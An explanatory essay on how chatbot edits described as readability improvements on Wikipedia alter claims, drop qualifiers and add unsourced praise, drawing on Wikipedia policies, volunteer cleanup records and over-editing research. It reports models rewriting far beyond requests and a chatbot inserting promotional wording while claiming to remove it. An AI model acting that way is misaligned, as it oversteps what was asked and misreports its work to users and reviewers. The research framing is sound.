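# Why AI edits described as refinements or readability improvements often change meaning or add unsourced content

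## Edits, edit summaries and sourcing on Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and almost anyone can edit it. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the English edition has 6.7 million articles and receives more than 3 million edits a month. Some of those edits are now made with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. An editor gives the chatbot a passage, asks it to "refine" the text or "improve readability", and saves the result with an edit summary that describes a light polish. Volunteers who check such edits have found altered claims, unrequested praise, unsourced statements and rearranged articles.

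Why does a request for better wording change what an article claims, and why does the edit summary so often fail to mention the change? How much would a narrower instruction, such as "correct spelling only", help?

### Saving an edit

To change an article, a person clicks "Edit" or "Edit source", alters the text, types a short note about the change and presses "Publish changes". Wikipedia's how-to guide on basic copyediting, as of August 2026, also includes a preview before saving. On most articles, readers see the new version immediately, and other people check it afterwards, if at all.

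Wikipedia's software keeps every version of a page with its date and time. Anyone can compare two versions in a diff, which shows the older text on the left and the newer on the right, highlights inserted and removed words, and leaves out most of the unchanged text. Editors can see the same display before publishing by clicking "Show changes".

Diffs make small changes easy to spot, such as one corrected misspelling in a long article, but they are less useful when an edit changes most of the text. The software matches the two versions line by line, so if an editor splits a paragraph and rewords it in the same edit, the second half typically appears as entirely new text, and the reader has to work out by eye what happened to each old sentence. A diff also compares only versions of the page, so a reader who wants to know whether a cited book or newspaper article supports the new wording has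 to check that source separately.

### The edit summary

An edit summary is a note that tells other editors what changed and why. It appears in the page's history, on the diff, and on editors' watchlists, which they use to follow particular articles. According to the July 2025 version of Wikipedia's page on edit summaries, a summary can hold about 500 characters, and nobody can reword it after publication. To correct a mistake in a summary, an editor can make a "dummy edit", a change with no visible effect, and put the correction in that edit's summary.

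Most summaries are far shorter than the limit, and a common one is "ce", for "copy edit". The how-to guide says "Copy edit" is fine but recommends something more specific, such as "Edited for tone". The advice on edit summaries says "I made some changes" is no better than a blank. It also warns that a summary that mentions one change and omits another can mislead anyone who would have cared more about the omitted one, even if the editor didn't intend to deceive.

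Summaries matter because there are so many edits, three million a month or about seventy a minute. A task description from Wikimedia, the movement Wikipedia belongs to, distinguishes two ways people catch bad edits that got past the automated filters. In fast patrolling, editors check watchlists or the site-wide list of recent changes and undo bad edits within seconds to minutes. Slow patrolling takes days and depends more on luck, because an editor has to come across the problem while reading or while looking into a user whose other edits caused concern.

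A patroller working quickly through a list of edits has to choose which diffs to open. Šakota and colleagues say the edit summary is the first thing content moderators see and is easier to scan than a diff. A summary such as "fixed spelling" gives the patroller a reason to skip the diff, which is sensible as long as people's summaries are accurate.

Many edit summaries are vague or misleading. The same researchers took 100 random edits to English Wikipedia from August 2023, 25 from each of four groups that ranged from people without an account to experienced editors. Two of the researchers judged every summary against Wikipedia's guidance. Both marked 23 of the 100 as vague or misleading, and at least one marked 46; the paper gives the share as about 35%. For people without an account, both marked 40% of the summaries and at least one marked 64%. For experienced editors, the figures were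 12% and 32%. The faulty summaries were usually vague or covered only part of the edit.

The exact figure is only a rough guide because the sample is small, the two coders disagreed on nearly a quarter of the summaries, and equal groups of 25 do not reflect who makes the edits on Wikipedia. But the sample covers edits of every kind, and it suggests that patrollers were relying on an inconsistent signal whether or not a chatbot was involved.

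### Three content policies and one sentence

Whether an edit did harm depends on what Wikipedia expects of a sentence. Take an invented one, from an article about a stone bridge:

> The bridge probably dates from the 1740s.¹

Suppose footnote 1 cites page 12 of a local history, where the historian writes that the shape of the arches suggests the 1740s and that no building records survive.

Verifiability is the requirement that readers can check a statement against a reliable published source. The April 2024 text of Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires the source to "directly support" the material as the article presents it, meaning that the source contains the information explicitly. The bridge sentence meets that standard because it presents the claim as fairly certain, as the historian does.

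Now an editor tidies the sentence by taking out one word:

> The bridge dates from the 1740s.¹

The edited version is shorter and arguably reads better, and the footnote is still in the same place, but page 12 contains no firm date. A reader who checks the book will find that the statement fails verification, and any editor may then tag or remove it. This is true even if the bridge does date from the 1740s, because an editor's certainty is not a source. Whoever added or restored the material must show that a source supports it.

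The Signpost (2026), the English Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, quotes an example from research that compared language models' edits with those of Wikipedia editors. The original text said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A human editor changed this to "treats", which suggests more certainty that the medicine works. Two versions from language models weakened the claim, to "claims to treat" and "provides services". All four wordings differ in meaning, and a source that supports one may well not support another. The human edit was the one that overstated the medicine, so the problem predates chatbots and is not limited to them.

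Original research, in Wikipedia's sense, means facts, analysis or conclusions that no reliable published source states. If an editor extends the sentence to "The bridge dates from the 1740s, which makes it the oldest in the valley", and no source compares the valley's bridges, the second half is original research. So is a conclusion that comes only from how two sourced facts are combined. The April 2024 text of Wikipedia's no original research policy gives two examples that combine the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with a count of 160 wars since its founding. One joins the facts with "but", which implies that the UN has failed, and the other uses "and" and puts "only" before the number, which implies the opposite. Both facts may be well sourced in either version. People add connecting words like these to make prose flow.

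The policy allows rewording, and editors are supposed to put sources into their own words, provided that they keep the "meaning or implication". A paraphrase that departs from the source violates the same policy, as the April 2026 text of Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models notes, so the lost "probably" is a problem under two policies.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires articles to describe their subjects and disputes without taking sides or promoting anything. Where reliable sources disagree, the article should give each significant view space in rough proportion to its prominence. The policy covers wording as well as content. The phrase "the graceful bridge" states an opinion in Wikipedia's own voice, even though it contains no checkable error. If a critic called the bridge graceful, the article can attribute the opinion to that critic by name and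 cite the review.

Wikipedians also speak of text–source integrity, the match between a statement and the source cited for it. An editor can break that match without changing the original words. Suppose the sentence becomes "The bridge probably dates from the 1740s and once carried the mail road.¹" The addition about the mail road has no source, but it comes before footnote 1, so a reader will naturally assume that the local history covers it too. Wikipedia's page on citation style, in its August 2026 text, calls an addition placed like this "highly misleading". It advises editors to put each footnote directly after the material it supports and to give anything new its own source. It also warns that moving sentences or footnotes can leave a claim next to the wrong source even when the wording stays the same.

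### Basic copyediting and rewriting

Basic copyediting corrects spelling, punctuation, capitalisation and simple formatting, with at most small local changes of style. Rewriting is rephrasing or reorganising that goes beyond this. The June 2026 text of Wikipedia's information page on large language models puts the boundary at "fundamental rephrasing". Cutting a redundant phrase or splitting an overlong sentence still counts as copyediting.

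If the bridge sentence had read "1740's", deleting the apostrophe would be basic copyediting. Changing the sentence to "Experts trace the bridge's origins to the 1740s" would be rewriting, and it would also attribute the date to several experts instead of one historian.

English Wikipedia's 2026 rules on language models depend on this boundary. On 22 March, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed "refinements" to an editor's own writing. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, the wording was "basic copyedits".

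In practice, the boundary of copyediting is blurry. The information page refers to the how-to guide for its definition, and that guide opens by listing readability among the things basic copyediting corrects, along with grammar, spelling and layout. So someone who asks a chatbot to improve readability and then writes "copy edit" in the summary may sincerely believe that the description is accurate.

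The boundary also doesn't separate safe edits from harmful ones. Removing "probably" looks like a minor style change, but it left the sentence unsupported by its source. The how-to guide similarly warns that changing even one passive sentence into an active one can easily alter the meaning of a whole paragraph. Yet a careful editor with the source open can rewrite a whole paragraph and keep every claim intact.

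A rewrite takes more checking than a spelling correction, which a reviewer can usually judge from the diff alone. The meaning of any rewritten sentence may have changed, so the reviewer may have to check each one against its source. An edit summary that describes a rewrite as a copyedit therefore understates the work a proper check would take.

### An edit made with a chatbot

An AI-assisted edit usually begins when a person copies a passage from an article into a chatbot and adds an instruction. Broad instructions such as "refine this" and "improve readability" ask for a quality without specifying which changes are allowed, whereas a narrow instruction such as "correct spelling only" specifies them. Over-editing, which means making changes that the instruction did not call for, is fairly easy to recognise after a narrow instruction. After a broad one, people can reasonably disagree about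 whether a given change was part of the request, which is one reason it is hard to say how often models over-edit.

The copied passage contains the footnote's number, or the code that produces it, but not page 12 of the local history. Unless the person also supplies the source or the chatbot can look it up, the word "probably" is the only evidence of how certain the date is.

A new version of the passage then comes back. For the bridge it might be this, which is again invented and packs more trouble into one sentence than most real edits would:

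> Dating from the 1740s, the graceful bridge is the oldest in the valley.¹

The sentence now has a firm date, an adjective of praise and an unsourced comparison with other bridges, all placed before the original footnote. It is fluent and grammatical, so someone who reads it to see whether it sounds right will find little to object to. The information page on language models describes the same trap, in which someone who spot-checks the output and sees no problems is inclined to accept all of it.

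The person pastes the new version over the old one, replacing every sentence in the passage, including those that needed no work. If they pressed "Show changes" before publishing, the diff would show that "probably" is missing, but this step is optional.

The last step is the edit summary, which some editors write themselves and others ask the chatbot to write. Those who write their own may naturally put "improved readability", since that is what they asked the chatbot for. According to the information page, using a language model to write summaries without disclosing it is strongly discouraged, and editors should mention in the summary any model that generated or modified the text. A summary that reads only "improved readability" doesn't tell a patroller that a chatbot produced the wording or that the text now presents a probable date as certain. To find out about the date, the patroller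 would have to open the diff and then check the book.

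## What volunteers have recorded about AI edits on Wikipedia

Much of the evidence about AI-assisted edits comes from volunteers who opened the diff, looked up the source and wrote down what was wrong, as the patroller in the bridge example would have had to do. On English Wikipedia, many of them work together in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which looks for text written by chatbots and repairs or removes it. Their records show in detail what can go wrong in an edit, but are much less useful for estimating how often it does.

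### WikiProject AI Cleanup and its catalogue

Three editors signed up as founding members of Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup on 4 December 2023, according to the project's May 2024 main page. One of them, Ellia Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, explained in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that a few editors had noticed unnatural prose in articles. They produced similar text with ChatGPT and so learned some of its catchphrases. The main page gave the article Amberlihisar as an example of the problem. It was created in January 2023 and passed Wikipedia's review for new drafts, and nobody discovered until December that its subject was fictional.

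Volunteers now collect signs of AI-written text on a Wikipedia advice page called "Signs of AI writing". In the June 2026 version, most entries describe one pattern of wording or formatting and quote real articles or drafts that contain it. Some also cite research on words that chatbots overuse. The list has to be updated as the models change. For example, "delve" points to text from 2023 or early 2024, because chatbots used the word much less by 2025.

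The volunteers warn that people also write in the ways listed, since the models learned from human writing. Missing citations are a poor clue, because more than 570,000 articles carry a tag asking for them and most of those articles are older than the chatbots. The listed habits only point to deeper problems, such as claims that no source supports. An editor who deletes "vibrant" and "pivotal" from a bad paragraph may leave its false claims in place and make them harder for the next person to find.

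### From a suspect sentence to the edit that added it

To find AI text, the June 2026 version of Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide suggests first searching for several suspect phrases at once, such as "fostering" together with "pivotal", because searching for one alone returns too many articles that contain no AI text.

The volunteer then has to find the diff in which the phrase first appeared. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the project, describes how tools such as WikiBlame help to establish who added a piece of text. The guide requires this step for any suspected text, mainly because of the date. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so it can't have written a sentence from 2015. According to the guide, text that matches the signs turns out to be too old "startlingly often".

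The original diff can contain evidence of AI use that later editors may have removed from the article, such as chatbot formatting or a remark the chatbot addressed to its user. The guide describes editors who repeatedly corrected invented facts or mismatched citations in someone else's AI text without knowing where the errors came from.

After finding the diff, the volunteer checks whether the cited sources support the text. The volunteer also looks through the same person's other recent additions, because someone who pasted one chatbot rewrite under the summary "copy edit" may have done the same on many other pages. If it isn't clear whether the person used AI, volunteers are advised to ask. By October 2026, volunteers could also take clean-up too large for one person to an AI noticeboard, a public page where others help examine the case.

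Checking that a cited source exists is not enough. 林 recounts that the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written paragraphs that cited German and French works. Both works were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

### Edits that passed as copyediting

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists the habit of replacing "is" and "has" with grander verbs, which volunteers find particularly visible in what they call AI copyedits. After one such edit, a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space and "features" four rooms. After another, the Malaysian newspaper *Harian Metro* "holds the distinction of being the first and oldest Malay-language tabloid". Earlier in the same passage, it is the first Malay-language *afternoon* tabloid, a narrower claim. The volunteers listed the edit for its verbs and did not record whether a source supports the broader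 claim.

The volunteers' catalogue quotes edit summaries that chatbots evidently wrote, including one about improved readability. These summaries show that people save AI rewrites under descriptions of light polishing. The catalogue does not give the result of a source check for those edits, so a reader would have to check the diff and the sources to learn whether a given rewrite damaged the article.

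Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new Wikipedia editors, many of them students, checks participants' edits with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. According to its report on 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, many participants said they were "just using Grammarly to copy edit". Staff found that Grammarly's smallest corrections never set off the detector, but text from its more advanced features did. Because Grammarly both corrects commas and generates new prose, these participants may sincerely have thought of both as copyediting. The report does not give the number of participants who offered this explanation or the number of their edits that changed a claim.

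One student in the same report asked a chatbot to make a draft more casual, then discarded the result because the student felt it no longer captured the intended point. The student could check this easily, having written the draft. Changes in meaning are harder to notice in a stranger's paragraph because the editor can't compare the result with what they had meant to say.

Volunteers describe people who make many harmless-looking edits to raise their edit count and gain more editing rights, which they then use for spam or vandalism. Since 2023, they have often made these edits with throwaway AI text or rewrites. The rewrites stay if nobody goes back through these users' contributions.

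The best-documented dispute over organised AI editing in these records involves the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors found errors in the translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origin, but Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad ones. Some articles had swapped sources or new unsourced sentences, and one about the French Senate election of 1879 had paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text.

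The association's public worksheet also included a readability task. Contributors were to paste the opening section of an article into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep only suggestions that made it more readable without changing its meaning. They were not to change the content unless they had checked Gemini's output. These precautions were sensible, but the case provides no evidence of whether they worked, because the errors that editors reported were in translations and nobody traced them to the readability task.

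The editors let the association's work continue, but decided that a translator who had received four justified warnings within six months for content that failed verification would be blocked the next time it happened. Other editors may then delete that translator's additions unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for them. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepted that errors occur and said translators would now run each draft through a second model to check for discrepancies with the original, in addition to human review.

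### How much AI text there is

By March 2026, when English Wikipedia tightened its rules, complaints about language models were taking up so much of administrators' reports that editors "were being overwhelmed", in the words of a person quoted by 404 Media. Researchers have separately used detectors and word counts to estimate what share of Wikipedia's text comes from AI.

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on newly created pages. They set the detectors' thresholds using pages from before GPT-3.5, which a chatbot of that kind could not have written, and treated the results as lower bounds. Both detectors flagged a markedly higher share of recent pages than of older ones. Because the study covered only new pages, it did not measure refinements,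 which change existing pages.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, used a method closer to refinement. They gave GPT-4o-mini the January 2022 versions of some of Wikipedia's best articles, with the instruction "Revise the following sentences". They measured which words became more common and by how much, then looked for the same shifts in real articles, using yearly snapshots up to January 2025.

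For a single word the calculation is simple. Suppose a word normally appears 100 times per million words, and revision by the model raises that by half, to 150. If the word now appears 100.5 times per million on Wikipedia, the observed rise is 0.5 where full revision would have produced 50, so the estimated influence is 1%. The researchers combined many words in one formula:

> influence = Σ (observed − expected) × expected × r ÷ Σ (expected × r)²

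Here "expected" is a word's average frequency in the 2018 to 2020 snapshots, and r is the proportional change when the model revises text. After the researchers also subtracted the drift already under way before chatbots, the result was about 1% in some subject categories.

This estimate depends on which words go into it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to use its vocabulary themselves. It is also a share of all the text in the articles, most of which people wrote before 2023, so the share among recent edits could be much higher. Because the estimate rests on word counts, it doesn't distinguish a faithful revision from one that changed every claim.

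Wiki Education ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178, or just under 6%. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT's release, and the share rose from term to term, so the average understates the later terms. About half the organisation's staff spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles. Only 7% had invented sources, but more than two-thirds cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not support the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification in this way.

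In the second half of 2025, when Pangram was checking edits almost as they happened, the system produced 1,406 alerts, of which only 314 (22%) concerned live articles. Most of the others came from sandboxes, the practice pages where participants do exercises and prepare drafts. An alert means that the detector classified newly added text as AI-generated, but the participant who added the text may not have generated it. Some participants had copied an AI-written passage from an existing article to work on it. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), an account of a panel held that September, reports the same experience in a university writing course.

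About 5% of the participants Wiki Education supported that autumn had an alert for a live article. The organisation had expected about 25% from the earlier trend, and it credits the difference to its training and to the emails it sent within hours of a suspicious paragraph. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was no untrained group for comparison. The 5% is also a poor guide to Wikipedia as a whole, where new editors do not get such emails.

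### How often a "refinement" changes the content

In the June 2026 text of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, volunteers say that models rewriting text "often insert promotional language while claiming they removed it". Their view of how often this happens is worth taking seriously because they have read hundreds of such edits, but they have mostly read the ones that attracted attention.

Because volunteers are more likely to notice damaging edits than harmless ones, their records can greatly overstate how often AI refinements do damage. For example, if 100 of 1,000 AI refinements damage the article, and volunteers notice half of the damaging edits but only one in fifty of the harmless ones, they will record 50 damaging edits and 18 harmless ones. They will reasonably conclude that about three-quarters of AI refinements do damage, when the true figure is one in ten. The records can also understate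 particular kinds of damage that are hard to notice. Volunteers can easily spot a paragraph full of phrases like "rich tapestry", but they may never record the loss of one "probably".

Wiki Education's two-thirds failure rate is the closest thing to a measured rate in these records, but it comes from new articles in which, as far as the detector could tell, a model had supplied much of the text. I expect refinements to fail less often, because a model that polishes an existing paragraph starts with claims that somebody may already have sourced properly, so it has less to invent. The finding still shows that fluent text with real citations can be almost entirely wrong.

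None of these counts measures how often edits described as refinements change the content. A study that did would take a random sample of article edits with summaries such as "copyedit", "refined" or "improved readability", including those that other editors later undid. Two people would then compare every changed sentence with the old wording and the cited source, without knowing whether a chatbot had been involved. They would check human edits with the same summaries in the same way, since people also overstate things when they tidy a sentence. Šakota and colleagues showed that labelling edits by hand is feasible, though they judged the summaries rather than the changes to the content.

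The researchers would have difficulty identifying which edits involved AI. Some editors disclose it and some leave chatbot code behind, but finding the rest would require a detector. If the detector misses small AI corrections, as Pangram did with Grammarly's, the AI group will consist mostly of heavy rewrites and the study will make AI copyediting look worse than it is. The researchers could avoid this by asking a group of editors to log their chatbot use as they work, but those editors would know they were being observed.

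The sample would also have to be large, because researchers would need roughly 400 AI edits to measure a rate of around 20% to within four percentage points. If one refinement in twenty involved AI, they would have to sample about 8,000 refinements to find that many. They would then have to read the sources behind each of the 400 and a similar number of human edits.

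## How a model carries out a request to refine or improve readability

Anyone sampling edits with summaries such as "refined" would first have to decide what counts as a refinement. Researchers who sort edits by purpose have found this difficult and disagree most about some of the categories closest to readability.

### What "refine" can cover

For *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (2017), Yang, Halfaker and colleagues worked with Wikipedia editors on a list of 13 reasons for changing an article. Four students with some editing experience then labelled about 5,000 random edits from the first half of 2016. An edit that served several purposes could have several labels.

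The table below gives six of the categories, with examples based on the invented stone bridge. The last column is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the students applied each label. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and researchers usually accept values above 0.7.

| Intention | What the edit does | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy editing | Rephrases, or improves grammar, spelling, tone or punctuation | "1740's" becomes "1740s" | 0.80 |
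| Clarification | Explains something already in the text without adding new information | "abutment" becomes "abutment, the masonry that supports each end" | 0.39 |
| Simplification | Reduces complexity or breadth, and may remove information | "probably dates from" becomes "dates from" | 0.53 |
| Refactoring | Moves or restructures text without changing its meaning | The date moves to the opening paragraph | 0.74 |
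| Point of view | Makes the tone neutral or removes bias | "the graceful bridge" becomes "the bridge" | 0.63 |
| Elaboration | Adds substantial new content | A new sentence covers the mail road | 0.73 |

A person who asks a chatbot to refine a paragraph could reasonably mean any of the first five. Some would also include elaboration, since a paragraph can read badly because something is missing. Even "copy editing" is broader here than basic copyediting, because it includes rephrasing and changes of tone.

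The students labelled copy editing fairly consistently but often disagreed about clarification and simplification. Agreement on clarification may have been low partly because they had few examples, as the label applied to fewer than 1% of the edits.

*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar collection called IteraTeR, built from Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and abstracts of scientific papers to help people develop better revision software. The researchers labeled each of 4,018 changes with a single purpose. The most common purpose, at 40%, was "clarity", which meant making the text "more formal, concise, readable and understandable". These goals can conflict, because a more formal sentence is often harder to read and a more concise one may leave something out.

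At least one of the three annotators disagreed with the label on 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity changes. In about 60% of those disagreements, the alternative label was "style" or "coherence" (how well the parts of the text connect).

Du and colleagues classify edits for clarity, coherence, style and fluency as preserving meaning, and put 22% of the changes in a separate category for new or updated information. But their example of a coherence edit turns "She works hard. She is successful." into "She works hard; therefore, she is successful." The edit links the sentences better, but in a Wikipedia article "therefore" would add a claim about why she succeeded, which would be original research without a source.

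*Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), which extended the collection, reports that many of the original edits had changed the content significantly. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of this field, describes a widely used scheme that counts simplification as a change of meaning, even when it only removes redundancy. Standard classifications can therefore disagree about whether a shorter, plainer sentence still makes the same claim, and a chatbot asked only to "improve readability" is given no definition to follow.

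### Generating the whole passage again

When a chatbot returns a corrected passage, it has usually generated the whole passage again, including the parts that needed no correction. A person correcting "1740's" by hand deletes only the apostrophe.

A model rewrites a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the instruction, the original passage and the text it has generated so far. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness. The original words tend to get high probabilities because they are part of the input, but the software could pick a different word at any step. For instance, if the original begins "The bridge probably dates", the new version could have "dates" straight after "The bridge", which is still fluent but omits "probably".

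Small risks add up over a long passage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passage has 300 words and each one independently has a 1% chance of an unwanted change. The chance that none of them changes is

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, and the average passage comes back with three unwanted changes. If the software regenerated only five faulty words and left the other 295 alone, the chance of no unwanted change would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%. To match that while regenerating all 300 words, the model could make an unwanted change only about once in every 5,800 words.

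Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that starts a sentence differently usually has to reword the rest to fit. Suppose instead that the passage consists of 30 blocks of ten words, and each block has a 1% chance of being completely reworded. The average is still three changed words per passage, but now about 74% of passages (0.99³⁰) come back intact, and the rest have at least one reworded block. An editor who tried the chatbot on two or three passages might see nothing wrong and trust it with the next one.

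The calculation also treats unwanted changes as copying slips, but evidence from computer code suggests that slips are only a small part of the problem. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. They therefore knew the smallest possible repair, which never touched more than two lines. For one function that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to check and clean the input in ways that nobody had requested. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs always worked, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model.

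The models at the low end of that range returned a working function and left almost everything else unchanged, so a model can reproduce text faithfully. Regeneration means any word can change, but it doesn't explain why one model adds 60 lines where another adds two.

Software can also change only selected parts of a text. Du and colleagues trained both generative models, which write the revised text from scratch, and edit-based models, which predict operations such as insertions and deletions. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to make arguments more appropriate for a discussion by suggesting separate edits to individual sentences. The user can accept or reject each edit without affecting the others. After several rounds of suggestions, the results were nearly as appropriate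 as those of a full rewrite.

Patching limits where a model can make changes, but it doesn't make those changes correct. A patch can remove "probably" as easily as an apostrophe. The person would at least see that deletion as a separate suggestion, instead of having to find it in a rewritten paragraph.

### Why models change more than they need to

Lack of skill doesn't explain over-editing well. Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced in each repair, as a share of the function's length, and subtracted the share that the smallest repair required. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of the functions, but its working repairs changed on average about 30% of the function beyond what was necessary. The excess for Claude Opus 4.7 was less than a quarter of that. Both models now have successors.

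Larger models did not reliably make smaller repairs. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 12.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Extra reasoning before the answer slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5's repairs became more complicated.

The researchers audited 100 large repairs. Of those they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

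In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models over-edited code most when the bug concerned which part of a list to use, although they fixed these bugs more often than any of the other kinds that provoked heavy editing. The researchers suggest that models take a small bug like this as a sign of wider trouble, then treat the surrounding code as suspect and add safeguards. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. Something similar could happen with prose, because "refine this" implies that the passage has faults without identifying them.

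#### The pull towards common phrasing

Models first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text, so they give common phrasing a high probability. Exact wording is often less common. For example, "the first Malay-language afternoon tabloid" is a more unusual phrase than "the first Malay-language tabloid", and a model that favors the more common phrase would drop "afternoon", which limits the claim.

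Researchers have partly tested this explanation. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise Wikipedia text and found that revision made certain words more frequent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that three models shifted essays in the same direction when revising them, as a shared pull would. But the revised essays were unlike any of the human ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the models simply favour what people usually write, though an average of many styles can also be unlike any single example.

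Neither experiment isolates the effect of learning to predict text, because developers train chatbots further before releasing them. A cleaner test would compare how much of the original wording a model keeps before and after that further training, using the same passages.

#### Training on human preferences

In one common form of further training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Suppose a rater sees two refinements of the bridge paragraph, one that only corrects an apostrophe and another that reads more smoothly throughout. The second looks more thorough and better written. If it has also lost the word "probably", a rater who hasn't seen page 12 of the local history can't tell that this is an error. Over many such comparisons, the model would learn to make edits that look like improvements, including some that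 damage the text.

This account is an inference from how the training works. *HyperEdit* (2025), which presents a model built for editing, describes InstructGPT as good at following instructions but prone to over-editing the parts that should stay the same. This is consistent with the account, since OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences. But to show that the preferences caused the over-editing, researchers would have to compare InstructGPT with a similar model trained without them.

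Researchers who used rewards to reduce over-editing provide better evidence that rewards matter. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On kinds of bugs that were not in the training, the model's excess changes fell to 5% of the function, and its general coding ability did not suffer. When trained instead to imitate example repairs, the model learned the particular bugs in the examples and did worse on new ones. Ziegenbein and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a score that took into account whether each edit kept the meaning, and their model's edits became more like those people make.

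These experiments show that training can change how much a model edits. They make the preference explanation more plausible, but don't identify which rewards, if any, led today's chatbots to over-edit.

#### Missing knowledge of the source

A chatbot that receives only the passage has neither the cited book nor the history of the wording. An awkward phrase such as "one of the earliest" may be a compromise that two editors reached after a long argument about conflicting sources. The chatbot cannot tell from the passage alone whether the source requires a qualifier or a previous editor added it out of habit.

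This explains why a harmful change can go unnoticed, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the model makes the change at all. A human copyeditor who hasn't read the source can still correct the spelling without changing the claim. In the coding experiment, the models had the whole function and still rewrote correct parts.

The importance of missing knowledge in edits to Wikipedia text is still an inference here, but it would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could give a model the same passages and instruction with and without the cited pages, and count the qualifiers it removed each time. If it removed nearly as many when it had the pages, not knowing the source would not be the main cause.

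These causes may also reinforce one another. A model is already likely to produce smooth, familiar wording, raters may have rewarded similar wording during training, and nothing in the passage shows that the original was more accurate.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should handle requests like these. *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and one of its examples is very close to a readability edit. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so "making substantive edits to content would be interpreting them ...". If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask what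 the person means.

By this standard, a readability edit goes too far if it turns a probable date into a firm one. To avoid this, the model has to recognise that the date's uncertainty is part of the content, which is difficult because "probably" is filler in many other sentences.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, tells models to avoid "overstepping" (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change.

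In one example, a user asks a model only to label the type of data each part of a short function handles. The function is meant to find the smallest number in a list but probably contains a bug. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and tell the user about it. When the output must contain only code, the model should still leave the bug in place, and OpenAI counts a silent repair as a violation.

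A chatbot that applied the same approach to the bridge paragraph would keep "probably" and might add, outside the revised text, that the paragraph doesn't explain who dated the bridge. But OpenAI's examples don't include readability edits, and the rule depends on what the user asked to change. Someone who asks for better readability has asked for different wording without saying where, so the rule leaves much of the ambiguity unresolved.

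Other parts of the Model Spec help a little. OpenAI wants its models to seek confirmation before doing things a request doesn't clearly imply, and to be open about side effects the user might not expect. A chatbot that followed this advice would mention removing a qualifier, and the user could then restore it or report the change in the edit summary.

Both documents describe aims, which the models may not meet. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match their document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing for OpenAI, call the Model Spec a "north star" and introduce tests that measure how well models follow it.

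Models often go further than either company intends. Ziegenbein and colleagues compared how people and language models edit arguments. They found that the models tended to make scattered changes that noticeably altered the meaning, while people made self-contained edits that preserved it. Wikipedia's volunteers describe a chatbot adding promotional wording while claiming to have removed it, which would break OpenAI's rules on both honesty and overstepping.

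The coding results are more mixed. Claude Opus 4.7's small repairs are close to what Askell and Carlsmith ask for, whereas GPT-5.4's 60 new lines are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice. This difference can't be attributed to the documents, because the models also differ in many other ways. A small repair to a Python function also doesn't show that the same model would leave a sourced paragraph alone, because code comes with tests that can reveal a harmful change and an encyclopedia sentence does not.

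## How rewording changes what a sentence claims

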